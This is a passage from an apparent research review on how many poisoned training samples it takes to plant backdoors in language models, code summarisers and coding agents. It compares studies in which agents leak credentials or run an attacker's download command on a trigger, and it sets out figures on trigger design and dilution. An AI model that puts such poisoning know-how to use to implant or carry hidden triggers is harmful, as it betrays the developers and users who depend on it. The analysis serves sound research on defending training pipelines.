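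The language-switching runs are a better test in this respect. Every clean example was a question with an English answer, so the examples of normal behaviour grew a hundredfold, and the number of poisoned examples needed still hardly changed. But no clean example contained the trigger, so none directly contradicted the backdoor. Clean examples of the opposite choice do contradict an untriggered bias.

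### How slowly the fitted equation grows

Souly and colleagues summarised the fine-tuning results with equations that they found by symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits the data. For Llama, with *n* examples in total and *β* poisoned ones, the search produced

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

With no poison, 0.86^*β* equals 1 and the ASR is 0.86/*n*, which is almost zero. As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero and the ASR climbs towards a ceiling of 86%. To find how many poisoned examples a given ASR requires, divide by 0.86 and take logarithms:

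0.86^*β* = ln(0.86/ASR) / ln *n*.

Taking logarithms again, and using ln 0.86 ≈ −0.151, gives

*β* = [ln(ln *n*) − ln(ln(0.86/ASR))] / 0.151.

Dataset size appears only in ln(ln *n*), the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. If we compare two datasets at the same ASR, the second term cancels. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples therefore adds

[ln(ln 100,000) − ln(ln 1,000)] / 0.151 = ln(11.51/6.91) / 0.151 ≈ 3.4

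poisoned examples, whichever ASR the attacker wants:

| Examples in total | Poisoned examples for 50% ASR | Poisoned examples for 80% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 30.2 |
| 10,000 | 18.8 | 32.1 |
| 100,000 | 20.3 | 33.6 |

If the attack needed a fixed percentage, the 50% column would rise from 17 to about 1,700. The equation for language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*), has a similar form. With that equation, the number of poisoned examples needed rises by about five over the same range. The equation for Pythia does not include dataset size.

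Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas behave alike within the range they studied, that adding or removing a few data points can change the resulting equation, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the search may use.

The equations don't closely match the experimental results. The Llama equation caps the attack success rate at 86%, yet one Llama model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. The GPT-3.5 equation predicts an 80% success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. The weak dependence on dataset size is more believable than the constants because it also appears in the raw results. However, the data end at 100,000 examples. The Llama equation implies that growing the dataset from a thousand examples to a trillion would require only nine more poisoned examples, and the experiments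 don't support a prediction that far out.

### What the experiments leave open about code

None of these attacks required the model to write anything specific. Any gibberish would do, and a model that switches to German or gives a harmful answer uses abilities it already has. An attacker who wants a flaw in a program needs the model to write a particular kind of line in the right place and keep the surrounding code working. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues sort earlier backdoors by how they change a model's output. Most just make the output collapse, and inserting vulnerabilities into code is one of only two on the list that do something more complicated. Souly and colleagues leave to future work the question of "whether data requirements scale with the complexity of the behaviour to be learned".

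Anthropic's post states more directly that it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for "more complex behaviors, such as backdooring code or bypassing safety guardrails", which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish. The remark about guardrails must refer to pretraining, since the fine-tuning experiments did bypass them. The post also gives a practical reason for choosing gibberish. Backdoors "such as those producing vulnerable code, can only be reliably measured after fine-tuning", so every pretrained model in a comparable study of code would need fine-tuning before anyone could test it reliably.

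The experiments are also limited in scale. The largest corpus has 260 billion tokens, less than half as many as the joined repositories alone in the Qwen recipe, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that poisoning the data pipeline has become more plausible, but points out that gibberish in a small model does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

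### Later tests with other behaviours

None of the 2026 studies below repeated the gibberish experiment on a larger corpus. They planted other behaviours, and in some of the studies the number of poisoned files seems to matter more than their share of the corpus.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a bias that needs no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

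Each model was trained at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens, so the number of poisoned tokens grew with the corpus. At the lowest rate, the preference shifted by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, which had trained on twenty times as many tokens, both clean and poisoned. If only the rate mattered, the shift should have been the same in both models.

Their results also allow a comparison that they did not make themselves. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so some pairs of runs had nearly the same amount of poison in corpora of very different sizes:

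| Poisoned tokens | Shift in the smaller corpus | Shift in the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.3 million | 9.5 points (2.6 billion tokens) | 11.1 points (28 billion tokens) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 16.0 points (6 billion tokens) | 11.2 points (52 billion tokens) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 points (2.6 billion tokens) | 17.6 points (28 billion tokens) |
| 5 to 6 million | 20.1 points (6 billion tokens) | 18.7 points (52 billion tokens) |

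The larger corpus in each pair has about ten times as much clean text, yet in three of the four pairs the shifts are within two points of each other. The last two pairs are weaker evidence, because the effect levels off at around 20 points. In the second pair, the larger corpus weakened the bias. The larger corpora were also used to train larger models, which may have learned more from each passage. The shifts were measured before post-training, which removed most of the shift in the two largest models. Still, the amount of poison predicts the strength of the bias much better than the poisoning rate does, and this untriggered pretraining bias is closer than gibberish to what an attacker might want from a code model.

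The passages averaged only 37.5 words, and each run used only 40 of them. Even the smallest amount in the table is thousands of copies, so these results are not evidence that 250 would be enough. Graf and colleagues still borrow the figure of 250 to estimate how many web pages an attacker would need to post on.

A different kind of bias depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to love a certain subject, such as Catholicism, wrote short answers to everyday requests. The team removed every answer that visibly favoured the subject and fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 model on the rest, but Gemma-3 still picked up the preference. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has the same 40% poisoned share. Draganov and colleagues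 contrast this with the 250-document result.

The test covers only a twofold range, at poisoning rates that no outsider could reach in a public corpus. But the clean data may explain why its result differs from that of Graf and colleagues. Here, the clean answers responded to the same kind of everyday request as the poisoned ones, and no trigger marked when the model should show the hidden preference. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, most of the added web text had nothing to do with Boeing or Airbus. If so, biasing a code model towards an obscure library would be closer to the Boeing and Airbus experiment, while biasing something programmers write every day would be closer to this test.

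Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. Every request for these lists included a particular name, which served as the trigger. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without the name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared. They attribute this to the ordinary lists teaching the model to associate the unusual behaviour with the name rather than the task.

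With the 100,000 clean lists in place, about 500 poisoned ones were enough. Clean data helped the backdoor only up to a point, and once an average training batch held less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. The poison was far sparser in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, yet the gibberish backdoor still took hold, so the point at which dilution weakens a backdoor must depend on the behaviour or the training method. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier attack on preference data, the human judgements that developers use to train assistants, which failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

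The later study closest to code is the one by Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor makes a command-line agent run the attacker's command. Besides the failures at 250 documents, they tried 50,000 documents of the same kind in three corpora, each with its own model. After post-training, at least one of 32 attempts contained the command for this share of prompts:

| Model | Corpus, in tokens | Poisoning rate | Prompts with at least one success |
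|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage explains this pattern. If the count decided the outcome, the three results should be similar, and if the rate did, the first should be the highest. But each row is a single run, and chance strongly affects the results. With the same trigger at a rate of 0.1%, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. For this behaviour, with documents of about 200 tokens, the threshold count is clearly far above 250, but single runs this noisy cannot show whether it grows with the corpus.

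## Does a fixed number also hold for code tasks and coding agents?

The fixed-number finding holds only partly for code. In the code experiments closest to those of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned samples usually predicts success better than their share of the data does. But none of the experiments covers a wide enough range to show that the number needed stays fixed, and in one of them, a number that had worked well almost stopped working at a larger dataset size.

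### Twenty poisoned functions in ever larger datasets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to describe Java functions in a sentence. In each poisoned sample, they added a trigger to the function and replaced its description with a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeds if the model outputs exactly that sentence for a new function that contains the trigger. Such a backdoor could mislead code reviewers by making the model describe dangerous code as harmless.

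They chose 20 poisoned samples because half of the repositories in their dataset, CodeSearchNet, contribute at least 20 functions, so an attacker could reach that number by poisoning every function in one such repository. They then kept the 20 samples while enlarging the dataset from 100,000 samples to 300,000 and finally to the full training set of 454,451.

The experiment used three types of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same line in every poisoned function, and a grammar trigger varies within a set pattern. For the third type, a language model writes a different line for each function, which makes the trigger harder to notice but also harder to learn. The table gives the ASR with 20 poisoned samples:

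| Samples in total | Model | Fixed trigger | Grammar trigger | Model-written trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 200,000 | CodeT5 | above 70% | mostly above 50% | above 50% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | CodeT5+ | above 60% | mostly above 50% | above 50% |
| 300,000 | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 51.8% | below 2% |
| 300,000 | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 10.3% | 49.4% |
| 454,451 | CodeT5 | 2.16% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 454,451 | CodeT5+ | 2.94% | 0.16% | 0.02% |

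PLBART is missing from the table because its ASR was zero at every size from 100,000 to 300,000, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on the full set.

The paper's two headline figures, 20 samples in 300,000 and 20 in 454,451, therefore describe very different results. The claim of more than 80% success applies only to CodeT5 with the fixed trigger on the 300,000-sample dataset. When Wang and colleagues write that 20 samples in 454,451 successfully implant a backdoor, they mean that the ASR is above zero. The best ASR at that size was 14.1%, or about one triggered function in seven, and no other combination reached 3%. Even 2% is a real effect, because a clean model would score about zero, but 20 samples was below the threshold count for the full dataset.

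Some of the variation is probably chance. Attack success on CodeT5 with the grammar trigger fell to 10% at 250,000 samples and rose back to 51.8% at 300,000, although the extra samples were all clean. Chance is less likely to explain the drop on the full dataset, where all six combinations did worse than at 300,000.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why the drop was so steep. In a dataset of 10,000, the ASR usually rose from zero to above 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. Because this range is so narrow, a small increase in the number needed can make a strong backdoor almost completely ineffective. Perhaps 25 or 30 samples would have restored the attack on the full dataset, but Wang and colleagues tested only 20.

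The 10,000-sample results also allow an estimate of how fast the required number of poisoned samples grows with dataset size. Eight poisoned samples in 10,000 gave CodeT5 an ASR of 51.4% with the fixed trigger. At the same poisoning rate, a dataset of 300,000 would contain 240 poisoned samples, but 20 were enough for an ASR of 82.9%. The number needed for about 50% success therefore grew at most 2.5-fold while the dataset grew 30-fold. For PLBART, eight samples in 10,000 gave an ASR of 89.1%, but 20 in 100,000 gave an ASR of 0%, so the number needed more than doubled while the dataset grew tenfold. These PLBART results fit a fixed percentage as well as they fit slower growth.

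Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider both the number of poisoned samples and the poisoning rate, a more modest claim than that a fixed number is enough. They point out that poisoning 0.01% of 10,000 samples, or one function, produced no backdoor, but poisoning 0.01% of 200,000 samples, or 20 functions, worked with all three trigger types on CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) had reported a similar pattern in models that learn from images and their captions. Attack success stayed almost constant as the dataset grew, and changed by a statistically significant amount only when 75 poisoned samples were mixed into more than a million. In both cases, a given number of poisoned samples still worked after a good deal of clean data was added, but there was a limit to how much.

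### Fine-tuning an agent with up to 3,181 poisoned conversations

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data independently, so their experiment tests more directly whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to leak credentials in 161 runs, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. Near the point where the attack began to work, they ran each combination with four random seeds.

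As mentioned earlier, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached their standard of 90% success. This was true even when 750 poisoned conversations made up 49% of the training set. Other runs succeeded with a much smaller share but a larger number:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs with a working backdoor |
|---|---|
| below 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15% to 25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25% to 35% | 22 of 48 |
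| 35% to 45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45% to 55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55% to 65% | 17 of 20 |
| above 65% | 4 of 4 |

Pallakonda and colleagues emphasise that the success rate falls between the third and fourth rows, and conclude that the share does not predict success. The dip is weak evidence, since two more successes among the 17 runs would have removed it. Otherwise the success rate rises with the share, partly because the runs with the highest shares also had many poisoned conversations. The failures at 49% are better evidence for their conclusion, because if only the share mattered, a backdoor that could work at 25% should also have worked at 49%.

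Even in this comparison, a smaller training set also meant less training, because every run made two passes over its data. With 32 conversations per training step, a set of 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations gives about 100 steps. A set with 1,100 poisoned and 3,181 clean ones, where poison makes up about a quarter, gives about 270. The smaller run might have failed because it ended too early, not because it had too few different poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the number of training steps.

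The figure of 750 is also a lower limit and does not reliably work. Even with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, two of four runs missed the 90% standard, one at 88.6% and the other at 23.1%. Pallakonda and colleagues do not give a probability of success for any one combination, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true probability from about 7% to 93%.

Clean data did clearly affect when the backdoor activated. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, 20 of the 27 agents with a working backdoor also leaked credentials on more than 2% of ordinary requests, which did not contain the trigger. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, only 5 of 36 did. The median agent with a backdoor leaked credentials on 94% of ordinary requests with 795 clean conversations, and on 0.3% with 3,181.

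So the agent still learned to leak, and the clean data only taught it when not to. This fits Clarke and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, that clean examples can help tie a behaviour to its trigger. It matters mainly for small fine-tuning sets, because clean files in a public code corpus far outnumber any that an attacker could add.

Pallakonda and colleagues infer that a bigger clean corpus does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their data support this only over a fourfold range of clean data, for one model and one type of attack. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments covered a hundredfold range, but with simpler behaviours. In the summarisation experiment, the attack on CodeT5 also seemed to resist dilution between 100,000 and 300,000 samples, but its success rate dropped just beyond that range.

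### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

An outsider who publishes files is unlikely to be able to supply half of an agent's fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues studied a more realistic attack, in which the attacker can add documents only to the pretraining corpus and all later training data is clean. They pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on web text and then turned them into command-line agents in three stages. They first fine-tuned the models on roughly 140,000 examples, about half of them covering terminal commands and programming. They then trained the models on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for safety, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

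The backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's code. One version has a rare string as its trigger, which the attacker must get into the text the agent reads. The other has ordinary text that can appear naturally in a user's request. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for the following share of prompts, averaged over three seeds:

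| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived three stages of clean training. The smaller agents kept it too, though at lower rates. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only capability would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

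Hu and colleagues call this 32-answer measure Pass@32. If every attempt on a prompt has the same independent probability *p* of success, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³².

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, Pass@32 is about 27%, so the measure can make a rare event look common. Comparing Pass@32 with the single-attempt rate also shows whether the successes are spread evenly over the prompts. In the 0.1% run below, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If these successes had been spread evenly, Pass@32 would have been about 73%, but it was 20.0%. The agent was therefore fairly likely to run the command on some prompts and very unlikely to run it on most others.

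To see how little poison would suffice, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. They ran each rate with one seed and measured the finished agents:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

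The two lowest rates correspond to 8 and 14 successes on 1,000 test prompts. The smaller amount of poison produced slightly more successes, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the noise of single runs. That is plausible given the wide spread between seeds noted earlier. The 0.1% run in the table was the most successful of three, so the fall from 20.0% to 0.8% probably overstates the effect of using less poison. The fall from the three-seed average of 10.5% is still large.

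The 2,500 documents had some effect, since the same agent never ran the command without the trigger. But a success rate of seven in 10,000 is far too low for a reliable attack. For this trigger, even half a million documents fell well short of the 90% standard that Pallakonda and colleagues used.

These three runs can't separate count from rate, because all the corpora contain 100 billion tokens and the two therefore fall together.

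Hu and colleagues did train on smaller corpora, but they changed the model size at the same time, so their results allow only one comparison at a fixed model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a Pass@32 of 20.8% with the rare-string trigger. Three models of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens with about 500,000 poisoned documents, reached only 0.3% to 9.4%. These three had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate, so their backdoors should have been stronger whether count or rate decides the outcome. Perhaps the longer clean training weakened the backdoor, or perhaps the single run on the smaller corpus scored unusually high by chance. More runs on the smaller corpus would help to decide between these explanations.

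### Why the counts run from 20 to thousands

A large part of the gap comes from how the researchers trained their models and what they accepted as success:

| Study | Poison count | Passes over the data | Times the model saw a poisoned sample | Size of one update | Standard behind the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 10 | 200 | 1 function | any success above zero on the full dataset |
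| Pallakonda and colleagues | no success below 750 | 2 | 1,500 at 750 conversations | 32 conversations | 90% of triggered requests |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 on 100 billion tokens | 1 | 2,500 | about 786,000 tokens | any success in 32 attempts |

The poison count differs by a factor of almost 40 between the first two studies, but the number of times the model was trained on a poisoned sample differs by a factor of only 7.5. Wang and colleagues also updated the model after every function, so each poisoned function was the only sample in its update. They chose this setting because it favours the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a poisoned document of 200 tokens made up about one four-thousandth of the text used in an update.

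Different standards of success widen the gap further. If Wang and colleagues had required a 90% ASR, 20 poisoned samples would have failed for every model and trigger at 300,000 samples. The agent with a 23.1% success rate did better than any summariser trained on the full dataset, so by a looser standard the minimum for agents might well have been below 750.

The behaviours also differ. The summariser only has to repeat one sentence whenever the trigger appears. The agent in the Pallakonda study has to add a harmful action to a correct one, in the right format, while continuing with the user's task. The agent's clean examples were also harder to tell from the poisoned ones, because each conversation had a clean and a poisoned version that differed only in the trigger and the extra action. A model may need more examples to learn such a fine distinction.

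A result from a non-coding task supports the idea that the task matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that an attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model became reliable at about 23 poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues needed hundreds, even though they used a model from the same family and the same training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The method alone therefore can't explain the difference. *Kerkoporta* also concludes that coding agents require a more complex attack than chat models, because fine-tuning only on poisoned examples damaged the agents' ordinary coding performance.

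Hu and colleagues trained their model on poisoned documents in the form of web text, then tested it as an agent that receives requests in a conversational format absent from those documents. The attack's success depended heavily on how the documents presented the link between trigger and command. At the same 0.1% poisoning rate and with the ordinary-text trigger, one document style gave the 4-billion-parameter agent a Pass@32 of 92.7%, and another gave it 3.2%. Switching to the rare-string trigger lowered the 92.7% result to 10.5%. Such large differences at a fixed poisoning rate make a single threshold count for coding agents unlikely. At most, the count for a particular attack might stay the same as the corpus grows.

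### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that pretrained code models on corpora of different sizes while keeping the number of poisoned files fixed. Wang and colleagues enlarged a fine-tuning set instead, as Aghakhani and colleagues had done for code completion. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, but their corpus was general web text, which probably contains far fewer competing code examples than a code corpus.

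The three main studies in this section are also limited as evidence about insecure code, because the attacker's output in each is essentially fixed, whether a sentence or a command. Hu and colleagues describe inserting flaws tailored to each program as an open problem, and they do not claim that this behaviour would survive post-training as well as a memorised command does.

The computing time required helps explain the gap. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 H200 processors to pretrain one 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, not counting post-training. Testing three poison counts in three corpora with three seeds each would take 27 pretraining runs. If each took that long, they would need about four months on the same processors, although runs on smaller corpora would be shorter. Smaller models would train faster, but the 0.6-billion-parameter agents learned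 this backdoor poorly. Their average Pass@32 was 13.1% even for the ordinary-text trigger, so differences between corpora would be hard to distinguish from chance.

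## Why might a fixed number be enough, and when should it fail?

Without that experiment, the best way to predict whether a fixed number would be enough in a large code corpus is to understand why the number stayed nearly fixed elsewhere. The usual explanation is that training on clean data hardly changes how a model responds to a rare trigger, so a certain number of training steps on poisoned samples can teach that response, however much clean data surrounds them. If that is right, a fixed number should stop being enough when the corpus is so large that the model forgets each poisoned sample before training reaches the next one. It should also stop being enough when the attack targets ordinary suggestions, because clean code keeps training the model to do the opposite.

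### How a model learns a rare trigger

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If it gave the next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and training adjusts the parameters to raise *p* slightly. This pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the push is strongest for tokens the model gave a low probability.

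When a model first trains on a document in which a trigger precedes a payload, it gives the payload a probability near zero, so training pushes it toward the payload almost as strongly as it can. Each further poisoned document raises the payload's probability after the trigger. As that probability approaches one, the push weakens and additional poisoned documents have little effect.

A clean document works against the backdoor only if it contains the trigger, or something the model treats like it, followed by a normal continuation. If only the attacker writes the trigger, almost no clean document does this. Training on clean text still changes the parameters that hold the association, but with no consistent tendency to undo it. Ten times as much clean text then means ten times as many training steps that are nearly irrelevant to the backdoor.

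Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate updates include poisoned data. In a very large corpus, poisoned documents scattered at random nearly always fall into separate batches, so the number of poisoned documents is also the number of these updates.

Another of their results fits this account. They trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poisoned text and then continued with clean text. At first the model switched to German after the trigger and also after some strings that only resembled it. Clean training soon corrected most of those mistakes, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

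Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found with number lists. They also showed this in a small image classifier, which they trained on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. The patch and the digits 0 to 4 always occur together in the poisoned pictures, so either could explain the label until the clean pictures rule out the digits.

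However, clean data did not remove the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on outdated bird names, always in answer to a user called Michael. With 600 of these poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model took on a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, it did so in 7.7%.

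In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solve a very simple classifier exactly to find how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the data is poisoned. As π falls, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the classifier cannot adapt its internal features to the data, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can, as real networks do. If the clean data grow a hundredfold while the poison count stays the same, π falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The trigger must then be about ten times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

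Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with a near-constant count, but it doesn't explain one. If the trigger stays the same, both formulas still require a constant share of poison, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for the larger corpora. The mismatch may arise because the theory assumes that clean data vary somewhat in every direction, including the trigger's. The theory measures a trigger's strength relative to that variation. If a string never occurs in clean text, there is almost no variation in its direction, so it may behave like an extremely strong trigger.

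The account also depends on the trigger being simple. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only when every string in a set of one to ten appears in the input. The number of samples needed rose with the size of the set. With nine strings, some runs missed the study's accuracy target even with 10,000 samples, and with ten strings most did. A model can learn a single-string trigger from the presence of that string alone, but with ten strings it must also learn not to respond when only nine appear. An attacker who wants a backdoor to activate only when several conditions are met should therefore expect to need far more than 250 samples, whatever the size of the corpus.

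### Forgetting between one poisoned document and the next

A fixed number of poisoned documents is spread further apart in a larger corpus. With 250 of them, the average gap was 24 million tokens in Souly and colleagues' smallest corpus and about a billion in their largest. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would be 60 billion.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how much a model forgets in such gaps. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages of invented facts, such as the history of a government on Mars. In one version, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps. Each appearance immediately made the model more likely to complete the fact correctly, but the gain then shrank. It shrank roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model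 lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

The amount of text the model had already trained on made little difference. Snapshots taken after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally from each appearance. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that earlier clean training did not protect Pythia. The clean text that comes after each poisoned document is what matters.

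Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold". If a fact reappears in training only after the gain from its last appearance has vanished, the gains never add up, and the model does not learn the fact however long training lasts.

A toy calculation shows what such a threshold does to a poison count. Suppose each poisoned document adds one point, the backdoor works at 100 points, and the model loses a fixed share of its points in every gap:

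| Share lost in each gap | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 106 |
| 0.5% | 139 |
| 0.8% | 201 |
| 1% | never reaches 100 points |

When the model forgets little between poisoned documents, the number needed hardly changes. As it forgets more, the number climbs steeply, and soon no number is enough at that spacing. The attacker can still succeed by publishing more documents, which shortens the gaps. But if the gap must stay below some limit *G*, a corpus of *D* tokens needs at least *D*/*G* poisoned documents, so the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus. The same attack can therefore need a fixed number of documents in small corpora and a fixed share in large ones. This may be why Wang and colleagues' 20 poisoned functions nearly stopped working in the largest dataset.

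Models forget less than in the toy calculation because forgetting slows down over time. If forgetting follows a logarithmic curve, widening the gap between poisoned documents from 24 million tokens to a billion, a 43-fold increase, causes about as much extra forgetting as widening it from a billion to 60 billion. The gibberish backdoor survived the first increase, which is some reason to expect it to survive the second. But the models also grew as the gaps widened, and larger models may forget less or learn more from each document.

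### The same insertions in a corpus five times as large

The Hubble models vary corpus size independently of model size. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into both corpora, with between 1 and 256 copies of each. The insertions came to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

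When a text appeared the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised less in nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If that held for poison too, an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number of files.

The comparison shows that the number of copies alone doesn't decide the outcome, but it leaves open whether their share of the corpus alone does. If it did, five times as many copies in the larger corpus would produce the same memorisation as the original number in the smaller one. The released models come close to allowing this check, because the copy numbers mostly rise fourfold at each step.

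Wei and colleagues also varied when the texts appeared, in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. A model given the texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter memorised more than one given them throughout. So a model can forget texts almost completely over tens of billions of tokens.

The gibberish backdoor may have held up so well partly because of how Souly and colleagues measured success. With 250 documents, most of their models were far above the threshold, so the backdoor could have weakened a good deal in larger corpora and still counted as working. The content also differs from Hubble's passages and biographies, which consist of ordinary words. Training on the rest of the corpus keeps changing what the model predicts after such words. The model also has to remember the passages and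 biographies in detail, whereas it can learn the same simple rule from all 250 gibberish documents.

An insecure line of code falls somewhere between the two. A rare trigger would protect it from some of the interference, but the payload is specific and made of tokens that appear constantly in clean code. The steady gibberish result therefore probably makes planting such a line look easier than it is.

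### A minimum frequency

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found in one experiment that learning depended on the number of examples and on their share of the training data. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people, which made up between 20% and 80% of the tokens.

When biographies made up at least about 40% of the training data, the training time needed to learn a given fraction of them was inversely proportional to their share. Halving the share doubled the time, so the number of times each biography had to appear stayed fixed. Below 40%, the time rose exponentially or faster as the share fell. At 20%, the model could recall almost nothing from the biographies after 512 billion tokens, although each had appeared about 3,000 times.

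Gu and colleagues explain the break by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most for each bit stored. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A* · *M*^(−α), plus a constant. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by α*A* · *M*^(−α−1). A bit spent on a fact lowers it in proportion to the fact's frequency *f* in the corpus. The fact is worth storing only if *f* exceeds a threshold that scales as

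*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1).

A given model learns a fact only if the fact's share of the training data is above a threshold, and training for longer doesn't help a fact below it. Larger models have a lower threshold. Gu and colleagues measured how fast the threshold falls with model size and found an exponent of 1.15, reasonably close to the theoretical prediction of 1.28.

In Chinchilla-optimal training, the corpus grows in proportion to model size, *M*. If the required share of poisoned documents falls as *M*^(−1.15), the required count changes as *M*^(−0.15). Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the count would fall by only a little over a third. An attack that needs a fixed share in any one model could therefore appear to need a nearly fixed count across the main runs of Souly and colleagues, which produced the 250-document result.

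Their extra runs, which changed the corpus but not the model, are evidence against this explanation. But those runs may all have been above the minimum frequency. In the 600-million-parameter model's runs, a poisoned document appeared on average once every 24 to 96 million tokens. In Gu and colleagues' failed run, a given biography appeared only about once every 170 million tokens, and the model was less than an eighth of the size. The two findings are compatible if a fixed count works only above some frequency.

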